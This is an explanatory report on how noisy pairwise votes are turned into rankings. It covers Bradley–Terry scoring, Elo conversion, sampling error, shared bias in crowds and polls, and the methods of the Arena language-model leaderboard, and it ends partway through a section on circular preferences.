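# Learning what people prefer from many noisy pairwise votes

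## Pairwise votes and the reasons they disagree

A pairwise vote is one person's choice between two options shown side by side. Suppose ten people read two answers to "Why is the sky blue?", one three sentences long and the other a page. Six choose the short answer and four choose the long one. Another ten people might split seven to three, or five to five. Yet from many thousands of such votes, researchers get rankings that change little from one large sample to the next, and they can build models that predict later votes better than guessing. People's votes differ partly by accident, which cancels out in a large count, and partly because their preferences differ, which an average doesn't show. These two causes are hard to tell apart.

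The psychologist Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* gave a statistical theory of such choices in 1927, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most researchers now use. In AI, researchers use the votes to rank language models (the programs that write a chatbot's answers) on leaderboards such as Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. They also use the votes to train reward models, which learn to score answers that nobody has judged.

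### Why researchers ask for a choice and not a mark

The ten readers could have marked each answer out of ten instead, but people use such scales differently. A strict reader might give the two answers 5 and 6 and a generous one 8 and 9, though both prefer the same answer by the same margin. If the strict reader marks only the better answer and the generous reader only the worse one, the worse answer gets the higher mark. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives this as a reason to prefer comparisons, and also claims that people compare more consistently than they rate. Marks for flavour have the same problem, and Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* lists food technology, marketing research and sport among the main fields that use the method.

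Comparisons also suit tasks where nobody can write down what a good answer is. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared rankings from pairwise results with rankings from benchmark scores. The benchmark scores gave a more reliable overall ranking. Pairwise results were better at identifying strong models that the benchmark scores undervalued, especially in text generation, but needed more data when ties were common.

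It is less clear whether seeing two answers side by side improves judgement, and some of the evidence comes from AI judges, not people. In *MENLO* (2025), language models marked answers much more reliably when they saw two at once. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that AI judges choosing between two answers favoured assertive or wordy ones, even when told to assess something else, while their absolute marks held steady. Seeing two answers together may make every difference between them more noticeable, including the irrelevant ones.

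A vote also doesn't record how much better the winner was. Statisticians infer this from how often each option wins, since an option that wins nine votes in ten is presumably further ahead than one that wins six in ten.

### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns this idea into a formula. It gives each option one score, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

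P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = A's score − B's score

A score difference of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. The difference is the logit of the win chance, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. Six votes to four give odds of 1.5, which correspond to a difference of about 0.41. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so analysts have to fix a zero point by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains.

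Leaderboards usually show these scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. One unit in the formula above equals about 174 Elo points, so a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

| Gap in Elo points | Difference in logits | Odds | Chance that the higher option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

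The six-to-four split corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. An option 50 points ahead still loses 43 comparisons in 100, although that lead can look decisive on a leaderboard.

With three options the scores take a little more work. Let a third answer, C, join the other two, and let ten people vote on each pair. A beats B by 6 to 4, B beats C by 6 to 4, and A beats C by 8 to 2. The arithmetic is simplest with strengths, where an option's strength is e raised to its score, so that A's chance against B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who devised the model for chess in the 1920s, well before Bradley and Terry found it independently, gave a rule for estimating strengths:

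new strength = the option's wins ÷ the sum, over all its comparisons, of 1 / (its own strength + its opponent's strength)

Every strength starts at 1, so each comparison adds 1/2 to the sum. Each option took part in 20 comparisons, so every sum is 10. Dividing each option's wins by 10 gives new strengths of 1.4 for A (14 wins), 1.0 for B (10 wins) and 0.6 for C (6 wins). The second round uses these new strengths. A's ten comparisons with B add 10/2.4, or 4.17, and its ten with C add 10/2.0, or 5, so A moves to 14/9.17, or 1.53. B moves to 0.96 and C to 0.53. Only the ratios matter, and by the tenth round they have settled at 1.78 to 1 to 0.56. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.58, 0 and −0.58, which puts A 100 Elo points above B and B 100 above C.

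| Pair | Votes | Fitted chance for the first option |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6 to 4 | 64% |
| B against C | 6 to 4 | 64% |
| A against C | 8 to 2 | 76% |

The fit reproduces each option's total number of wins (for A, 6.4 + 7.6 = 14) but not the result of each pair. Under the formula, odds multiply along a chain, so two results of 6 to 4 imply odds of 1.5 × 1.5 for A over C, or 69%, while the actual vote was 80%. The model has only two free differences with which to match three win chances, so the fit spreads the error across all three. With 100 options it would have 99 free differences for 4,950 pairs. Having so few lets analysts predict the outcome between options that were never compared. The drawback, which Fang and colleagues discuss, is that no set of scores can represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

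*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) restates the condition under which Zermelo's rule reaches the same solution from any starting values, which is that a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. An option that has never lost breaks this condition, and its estimated score goes to infinity. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the rule to reach the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster. Thurstone's theory uses the bell curve where Bradley and Terry's uses the formula above, but Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two fits are usually very similar.

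### Scoring a forecast

Researchers need to grade a fitted model's probabilities against votes the model has not seen, and most use log loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. When a model gives A a 64% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.45 if A wins and 1.02 if A loses. A 50% forecast has a penalty of 0.69 either way, and a 99% forecast that turns out wrong has a penalty of 4.6. Maximum likelihood, the usual method for fitting Bradley–Terry scores, chooses the scores with the lowest total log loss on the votes used for fitting.

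For the ten votes on the sky, the best constant forecast is 60% for A, with an average log loss of 0.673. That is only slightly better than the 0.693 from forecasting 50%, while forecasting 90% gives 0.984. Getting below 0.673 requires knowing something about the individual voters, which helps only if they differ in some lasting way. A small improvement in log loss can therefore matter more than its size suggests.

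### Five sources of disagreement

Thurstone built his theory on the observation that one person, shown the same pair on different occasions, gives different answers. He supposed that each option produces a fluctuating impression, and that the person picks the option whose impression is higher at that moment. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A person who chose independently each time, and picked their favoured answer 80% of the time, would also agree with themselves 68% of the time. The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the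 other answer, but these results make it hard to treat one vote as a firm statement of preference.

Carelessness explains only part of this. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, lists fatigue, mood, framing and recently seen examples as reasons the same person's answer changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports high rates of inconsistency, including circular preferences, among qualified evaluators who compared complex, high-quality answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgements varied within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset. It found a continuous spread from person to person, with no separate cluster of unreliable annotators that a researcher could simply remove.

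Votes can disagree because the prompts differ. The ten voters in the opening example read answers to one question, but voters on a leaderboard ask their own questions, and one language model may be better than another at programming but worse at poetry. Two people with identical tastes can then vote in opposite directions about the same two models. This variation recurs with the same kind of prompt, so it could be learned.

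A language model's answers also vary, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. It will often write two different answers to the same prompt, and one may contain an error. A vote between two models therefore compares only one of the possible answers from each.

People have lasting differences in taste. One reader prefers a three-sentence answer about the sky and another prefers a full page, and both would choose the same way next week. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement from lapses of attention, unclear instructions or errors as noise, which better procedure should reduce, and disagreement from people's beliefs and experience as signal, which researchers should record. This report uses similar definitions. Noise means variation in votes that would not recur if someone repeated the same kind of comparison, and taste variation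 means lasting differences between people in what they prefer.

Some differences are between whole groups, such as speakers of different languages or members of different professions. When Thurstone extended his theory from one observer to many, he thought it safe to treat a crowd like a single fluctuating judge unless it was "split in some curious way" for or against particular features. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies individual and group differences separately because a statistical model has to represent them differently. Members of a group share a tendency, so votes from some of them help predict the votes of others, whereas a purely personal taste doesn't help predict anyone else's votes.

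### What a single vote leaves open

One vote isn't enough to tell why voters disagree, as three imaginary crowds show. In each crowd, language model A wins 60% of the votes against language model B. In the undecided crowd, each member leans slightly toward A and has a 60% chance of picking it every time. In the divided crowd, 60% of members always pick A and 40% always pick B. In the unanimous crowd, members agree about every pair of answers, but A writes the better answer only 60% of the time.

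| Crowd | Votes for A | One person judges the same two answers twice | Two people judge the same two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 60% | agrees 52% of the time | agree 52% of the time |
| Divided | 60% | always agrees | agree 52% of the time |
| Unanimous | 60% | always agrees | always agree |

If each person votes once, on a fresh pair of answers, the three sets of data look exactly alike, however many people take part. Telling them apart requires asking the same person again or showing the same answers to someone else. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 0.41 in all three cases. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the model's formula from judges whose biases vary from person to person while the quality of each answer stays fixed, and notes that fixed judgements and varying performance lead to the same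 formula.

Real datasets contain few repeat votes from the same user. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes in an Arena dataset from January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. They write that fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to such data treats differences between users as noise around an agreed ranking. Statisticians can try to improve on this by assuming that the votes come from a few types of voter, each with its own scores. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies when the scores of two such types can be recovered. Fang and colleagues call these mixtures notoriously difficult to analyse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stronger negative result, that pairwise choices alone do not identify the hidden types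 and that researchers need people to rank three or more answers.

The ambiguity can change which option ranks first. Suppose that 60% of voters favour A by a score difference of 2, so each picks A 88% of the time, while 40% favour B by a difference of 4 and pick A only 2% of the time. A wins about 54% of the votes, but the average score difference across all voters is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B. The two measures disagree because the formula flattens out at large score differences, so strong preferences add little to the vote count. Aiyer and Shao prove that repeated votes by the same person on the same task can recover the ranking by average score, and that the number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the gap between options shrinks. With one vote from each person, adding more voters gives a more precise estimate of the 54% but cannot reveal the average difference of −0.4.

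## Why many weak votes give a precise average

When one option leads another by 100 Elo points, it wins 64% of the votes, so a single vote is weak evidence of which option leads. A few thousand independent votes are enough to estimate that 64% to within two percentage points. This follows from the law of large numbers, by which the leading option's share of the votes settles at its long-run value as votes accumulate. Some errors stay in the average however many people vote.

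### Weak agreement and a precise share

If 64% of a large set of votes favour A, two votes drawn at random agree 54% of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses. Both favour A with probability 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41, and both favour B with probability 0.36 × 0.36, or 0.13. More generally, if a share p of the votes favours A, two votes agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

If 100 votes split 64 for A and 36 for B, the 36 votes for B cancel 36 of the votes for A. This removes 72 votes, or 2(1 − p) of the total with p = 0.64, and leaves A ahead by 28.

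| A's share of the votes | A's lead in Elo points | Two random votes agree | Votes that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 50.5% | 90% |
| 64% | 100 | 53.9% | 72% |
| 75% | 191 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 382 | 82.0% | 20% |

Both figures depend only on p, so they are the same for 50 votes and for 50 million. This means that even if most Arena votes cancel out, as reported, that alone doesn't make the ranking uncertain.

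The average becomes more precise as the number of votes grows. If each vote for A counts as 1 and each vote for B as 0, one vote has a variance of p(1 − p), or 0.23, and a standard deviation of 0.48. The variances of independent votes add, so the number of votes for A in a sample of n has a standard deviation of 0.48 × √n. Dividing by n gives the standard error of A's share, 0.48/√n.

| Votes | Standard error of the 64% | 95% margin |
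|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 9.4 points |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 2,400 | 1.0 point | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |

More votes make A's share more precise, even though the error in A's total grows. In 100 votes, the total is typically about 5 away from the expected 64, and in 10,000 votes it is about 48 away from the expected 6,400. That error is ten times as large, but it is spread over a hundred times as many votes, so the error in the share is a tenth of what it was.

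With 2,400 votes, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 percentage points for a 64% share and 2.0 for evenly matched options, where it is widest. At a 64% share, a margin of two percentage points corresponds to about 15 Elo points. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes, so a margin of one Elo point would take about 500,000.

### Guessing the next vote

Knowing the share precisely doesn't help much in predicting the next vote. The best policy is to guess A every time, which is right 64% of the time. No model's accuracy can exceed the larger of p and 1 − p without further information, such as details of the voter, the prompt or the two answers. Log loss has a similar limit of 0.653, reached by always forecasting 64%. Forecasting 62% instead would raise the loss by only about 0.001, so more votes of the same kind could hardly improve the forecast.

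Extra information can improve predictions by more than the gain in accuracy suggests. Suppose that half the prompts are about programming, where A wins 80% of the votes, and half ask for poetry, where A wins 48%. A still wins 64% overall, so always guessing A is right 64% of the time. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt guesses A for programming and B for poetry, and is right 66% of the time. Accuracy rises by only two points, even though A's win rate differs by 32 points between the two kinds of prompt. Log loss shows the improvement more clearly, falling from 0.653 to 0.596.

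### Options that never met

With 100 language models, a million votes leave only about 200 for each of the 4,950 pairs. For two evenly matched models, 200 votes alone give a 95% margin of about 48 Elo points. The Bradley–Terry model gives a much smaller margin because it also uses indirect comparisons. For example, if A wins 64% of votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the model implies that A would win 76% against C.

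Uncertainty accumulates along such a chain. With 1,000 votes on each link, the 95% range for A's chance against C runs from 72% to 79%. About 630 direct votes between A and C would give the same precision as the chain's 2,000. But among 100 models, any two are linked by 98 such chains, each through a different third model, and the fit combines them all. If the models are evenly matched and each pair has 200 votes, the score difference between any two is as precise as 10,000 direct votes would make it. The margin falls from 48 Elo points, using only the pair's own 200 votes, to about 7.

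This gain depends on score differences adding up along a chain, and they don't add up when preferences run in circles. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, point out that circles can arise when people compare options on several qualities at once. In their model, every voter compares every pair, and each comparison has the same chance, above one half, of matching the truth, which may itself contain circles. They prove that when this chance is close to one half, the option most likely to be the best has the highest Borda count (its average chance of beating the others), so counting wins is enough to identify the likeliest candidates.

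Comparisons must also connect all the options into one network. Suppose voters compare A, B and C with one another, and D, E and F with one another, but never compare options across the two groups. Adding 5 to the scores of D, E and F changes no prediction about any comparison that took place, so even millions more votes within the groups couldn't show which group is better.

Comparing C with D would join the groups, but every comparison between the two groups would then depend on the votes for that pair. If C and D are evenly matched and 100 people compare them, the gap between the groups has a 95% margin of error of 68 Elo points, even if the scores within each group are almost exact. Leaderboards therefore need many comparisons between old and new models, or between specialised and general ones.

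### When a majority is right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet asked how often a majority picks the correct one of two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his theorem, which assumes that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

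If voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority of three is right 57% of the time, since all three are right with probability 0.166 and exactly two with probability 0.408. Among 101 voters, the expected number of correct votes is about 55.6, with a standard deviation of 5. A majority needs 51 votes, and it is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If voters are each right only 50.5% of the time, it takes 9,999 of them to reach 84%. An advantage one tenth the size requires about a hundred times as many voters for the same accuracy.

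The theorem requires a correct answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgements of taste may not have one. The arithmetic still works if "correct" means "what most people would choose". If 55% of all users prefer A, a random sample of 101 has a majority for A about 84% of the time. A researcher can use this probability to judge how far to trust the sample, but not whether A's answers are accurate or useful.

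Adding less accurate voters can make a majority vote less accurate. Someone who is right 80% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two people who are each right 55% of the time, because the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Independence is an even more demanding assumption. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they can still rely on the same misleading evidence. Suppose that people compare pairs of chatbot answers, and that each voter has a 60% chance of picking the more accurate answer on 80% of the questions. On the other 20%, one answer contains a fluent mistake, and the chance falls to 40%. Each voter is right 56% of the time overall, so if votes were independent, a majority of 1,001 voters would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But the mistakes lower every voter's chances on the same questions. The majority is almost always right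 on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right 80% of the time, and adding more voters would not improve that.

Researchers can treat votes as independent if they consider each set of shared circumstances separately. But they can then no longer assume that voters are usually right in every set, because some circumstances are misleading. The encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem that allows for this. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

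Some connections between voters do much less harm. *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) models people who form their opinions through conversations. Each conversation gives a noisy estimate of every option's quality, and each voter ranks the options by a weighted average of the estimates from their conversations. Two people who talk to each other therefore cast related votes. If all conversations are equally noisy and nobody relies too heavily on one of them, many voting rules still recover the true ranking as the number of voters grows, whatever the shape of the network.

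A person with few contacts is connected to few other votes, and a person with many has averaged enough conversations to be accurate anyway. The result depends on separate conversations having independent errors, so it would fail if everyone had read the same false article beforehand.

### Ten thousand votes from a hundred people

One person's votes tend to resemble each other, because the person's tastes affect all of them. Let ρ be the correlation between two votes by the same person, and let each person cast m votes. Each vote then has m − 1 companions from the same person, and each companion adds ρ times the variance of a single vote. The variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent votes. Dividing the number of votes by this factor gives the effective sample size:

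effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 people cast 100 votes each and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the 10,000 votes give about as much precision as 1,700 independent ones. The 95% margin around a 64% share is then 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 points if all 10,000 votes were independent.

A correlation of 0.05 can reflect substantial differences in taste. It would result if people's personal rates of choosing A varied around 64% with a standard deviation of 11 points, so that about two thirds of people had rates between 53% and 75%. Even if the same 100 people went on voting forever, their votes would never give a more precise average than 2,000 independent votes (100 divided by 0.05). Only recruiting more people can raise that limit, and doing so still wouldn't settle what an average over different tastes means.

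The problem can be serious even when the average number of votes per person is low. If 1,000 people cast one vote each and ten enthusiasts cast 100 each, the average is about two votes per person. With ρ at 0.05, these 2,000 votes are worth only about 575 independent ones. The 1,000 single votes alone would have been worth 1,000, so adding the enthusiasts' votes and counting every vote equally makes the estimate less precise. An analyst can avoid this by giving less weight to each vote from a frequent voter. The same calculation applies when votes share something else, such as a prompt that many people judged.

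### Errors that stay in the average

Collecting more votes reduces random error but not bias. Suppose voters favour long answers, and this raises A's share against B from 61% to 64%. The measured share is then three points too high for a researcher who wants to know how A would do at equal length. With 100 votes, the random error is about five points, which is larger than the bias. At about 256 votes it falls to three points, and beyond that the bias is larger. With 10,000 votes, the 95% range is narrow, from 63.1% to 64.9%, but it excludes the 61% that the researcher wanted.

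Whether voters' taste for longer answers counts as a bias depends on the purpose of the study. A company that wants to know which answers people choose would include it. The taste affects the comparison only if one model's answers are longer than the other's.

Random votes also have a lasting effect, because they pull shares towards 50%. If a fifth of voters click at random and the others choose A 67.5% of the time, A's overall share is 64%. This gives A a measured lead of 100 Elo points, compared with 127 among attentive voters. As long as the same fraction of voters clicks at random in every comparison, the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. The order can change when the careless voters come mainly from one group, because that group's preferences then count for less.

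A statistical model can sometimes correct for a leaning that only some voters share. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network rate notes attached to posts. The system models each rating using the rater's general generosity, the note's quality, and how well the note's slant matches the rater's leaning. It selects notes by the quality term alone, so a note supported by only one political camp tends to fail, even if that camp is the largest. The method needs raters with different leanings, because the model couldn't separate a leaning they all shared from the quality of the notes.

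### From a fat ox to opinion polls

The classic example of an accurate crowd comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where people competed for prizes by guessing what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) analysed 787 of the guesses. The middle guess was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of less than 1%, although half of the guesses were more than about 37 lb from the middle one.

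More than a century later, the econometrician Kenneth Wallis went through Galton's papers and found that Galton had miscopied some of the numbers. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) reports that the middle guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean guess, which Galton published after a reader asked about it, was also 1,197 lb.

The corrected figures also show how a vote can fail where a mean succeeds. One competitor guessed the correct weight, 1,197 lb, and ranked 353rd from the bottom, so 352 guesses were too low and 434 were too high. If the same people had voted on whether the ox weighed more or less than 1,197 lb, "more" would have won by 55% to 45%. A split that uneven would be unlikely if each guess were equally likely to be too high or too low. The mean was still right because the low guesses were further from the truth, but a pairwise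 vote, like the middle guess, ignores distance.

Galton thought the contest was a fair parallel to an election, since the average competitor probably knew as much about cattle as the average voter knew about political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that the great majority of competitors were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and judged weights for a living. The contest also had little of the shared influence found in politics, since, as Galton noted, no oratory had swayed the guesses.

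Opinion polls are a harder test, because many respondents know little about the subject and give different answers when asked again. But Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, found that the public's collective opinion was steady. They examined 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, the public's answers never moved by as much as six percentage points. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to detect swings back and forth, only 31 showed any.

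Page and Shapiro rejected the possibility that totals were steady because people chose at random each time. Random choices would divide the public evenly on every question, but the actual divisions varied widely and formed a coherent pattern across issues. In their later book, *The Rational Public*, they argue that collective opinion reflects stable shared values even though individuals' answers fluctuate.

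Steady totals are good evidence that random error has averaged out, but they are no evidence against a shared error, which would be just as steady. Page and Shapiro acknowledged this danger and suggested that American news tended to favour nationalism, incumbents and the status quo.

*The Irrational Electorate* describes a 1996 study in which the political scientist Larry Bartels tried to measure the error that remained in the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He compared well-informed voters with less-informed voters who had similar characteristics, and estimated how everyone would have voted with full information. The actual results differed from these estimates by an average of three percentage points. Incumbents generally did better than they would have with informed voters, and so did Democrats, by a smaller margin. Random error among 100 million independent voters would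 have been about 0.005 points. Bartels concludes that errors don't cancel when millions of people misunderstand the same fact or see the same persuasive advertisement.

The three points depend on the assumption that less-informed people, once informed, would vote like the well-informed people they resemble. People who follow politics closely may also differ in temperament or values, in which case some of the gap is not due to information. But the study at least tests for a shared error, which comparing repeated polls cannot do.

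Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, objects that some kinds of people know more about politics than others, so polls can represent their views more fully. Even purely random answers can then distort the result. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Everyone in the first is well informed, and 80% support a policy. In the second, only 20% would support it if everyone were informed, but half the group knows nothing about it and answers at random. Measured support is then 35% in the second group and 57.5% overall, although overall support would be 50% if everyone were informed. A larger poll would make the 57.5% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

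In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay for Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters' errors mostly lean in the same direction. In one survey, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest areas of federal spending, while only 14% named Social Security. Caplan also compared the public's survey answers with those of professional economists. Among non-economists, 47% called "too many immigrants" a major reason the economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of economists said it was not a reason at all. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race narrowed the overall gap between the two groups only a little, and adjusting for party and ideology slightly widened it.

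Answers to the spending question can be checked against the federal accounts, so they are firm evidence of a shared error. The comparison with economists is weaker evidence, because it shows a public error only if the economists are right. Votes between chatbot answers raise the same difficulty. Experts can often check a fact or run a program, but they have no similar authority over whether an explanation should be short.

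Caplan (2008) notes in *Majorities Against Utility* that voters who share a slight bias can still choose the better of two options if it is clearly better. A three-point bias in A's favour doesn't change the order if A would otherwise have had 61% of the vote, but it puts A ahead if A would have had 48%.

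## The Arena leaderboard: from millions of votes to one ranking

Researchers at Berkeley and other universities launched Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site collected and analysed votes in its first months. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its main text leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, 7 points above second place and 26 above tenth. With those gaps, it should win 51% of votes against the second-placed model and 54% against the tenth.

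### From a prompt to a score

A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models without naming them. The answers appear side by side, and the visitor can choose either one, declare a tie or reject both as bad. A visitor who can't decide may continue the conversation before voting. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible don't affect the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also removed conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name, since those voters might no longer have been judging blind.

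The Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena counts each tie as half a win for each model. This narrows the gaps between scores. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, of which 31% were ties. If model A wins 64% of the decisive votes and 31% of all votes are ties, A's share falls to 60% and its lead falls from 100 Elo points to 68. A small gap on the leaderboard can therefore mean that voters often saw no difference, as well as that they disagreed.

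Some pairs of models meet much more often than others. This wouldn't systematically affect the scores if the Bradley–Terry formula were exact, but otherwise the scores depend on which pairs met most. In the earlier example with three options, A beat B 6 to 4, B beat C 6 to 4 and A beat C 8 to 2, and the fit put A 100 points above B. With the same win rates, A's lead over B would be 117 points if voters compared A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, and 77 points if they compared A with C a tenth as often.

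Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the weight of each vote by the probability that the site would show that pair. A vote on a pair that appears ten times as often counts a tenth as much, which brings A's lead back to 100 points in both cases. In its current policy, Arena (2026) describes the resulting scores as unbiased no matter how it chooses the pairs. That is true if the aim is to estimate the scores models would get if every pair appeared equally often. The weights don't correct for which people vote or what they ask.

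Weighting also can't make up for missing votes. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that found Bradley–Terry rankings accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was more consistent when models had uneven numbers of comparisons. The ranking code that LMArena later released includes a correction for models with fewer votes, but a new model's score stays uncertain until enough people have judged it.

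### Margins of error and the choice of pairs

The usual formula for a margin of error assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Chiang and colleagues instead used "sandwich" standard errors, which account for how far the actual votes scatter around the model's predictions. In large samples, these margins are valid even if the model is only an approximation. Their formula still assumes that every vote is independent, so the margins are too narrow if a few people cast a large share of the votes.

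Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is its best possible rank plus the number of models whose intervals overlap its own. These ranges can be very wide. On LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a board with only 51,497 votes in mid-December, the first-place model scored 1,518 ± 33 from 377 votes, and its possible ranks ran from 1 to 23.

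Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes. For two models with 1,000 votes each, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 30 Elo points. The leader's advantage in November 2026 was 7 points, and reducing the margin of error to that size takes almost 20,000 votes on each model. The average model on the main board has about 43,000 votes, but recent models may have far fewer.

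The site can also choose which pairs to show so that it needs fewer votes. Chiang and colleagues proposed showing each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow its margin of error. For an evenly matched pair with 100 votes, one more vote narrows the margin eight times as much as for an evenly matched pair with 400, so the first pair would appear eight times as often. They tested the rule on votes simulated from fitted Arena scores. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a given precision took 6,800 votes with random selection and 4,400 with the new rule. Estimating the scores themselves took 17,200 votes with random selection and 16,400 with the new rule. This saving was much smaller because the Bradley–Terry fit already shares information between pairs.

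Arena's current policy is simpler. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, except that new and leading models appear more often.

### How experts judged the same answers

Chiang and colleagues also checked the quality of the votes. They took a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

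The experts agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. But both the crowd and the experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in most comparisons, so judges could have agreed often even without reading the answers. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of the crowd's verdicts and 89.4% of the first expert's. Two judges who picked GPT-4-Turbo at random at those rates would agree 75% of the time. The table gives this chance level for each comparison, treating every verdict as a win or a loss.

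| Judges | Agreement on Llama-2-13B battles | By chance | Agreement on GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

Agreement between the crowd and an expert was 5 to 12 points above chance in three cases and slightly below chance in the fourth. The check is therefore good evidence that the crowd and experts preferred the same model overall, but weaker evidence that they preferred the same answers.

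The crowd also saw a smaller gap between the models than the experts did. Its votes put GPT-4-Turbo about 250 Elo points above Llama-2-13B, while the experts' verdicts imply leads of about 370 and 330. Chiang and colleagues thought that voters disagreed with the experts mostly because they made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and that the experts disagreed with each other mainly because some prompts had no correct answer and either choice was defensible. Errors that many voters overlook matter more when comparing today's leading models than in a test where one model was clearly better. The voters may also have changed since 2024, as a later section discusses.

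### Whether one scale is enough

In July 2026 Xing tested whether Arena votes contain circular patterns that no single set of scores can represent. The 57,477 votes covered 64 models, but many pairs had met only a few times. Xing left out ties, kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes and used the largest group of models connected by those pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The scores of 32 models have only 31 independent differences to fit 74 win rates, so the results can conflict with a single scale in 43 independent ways.

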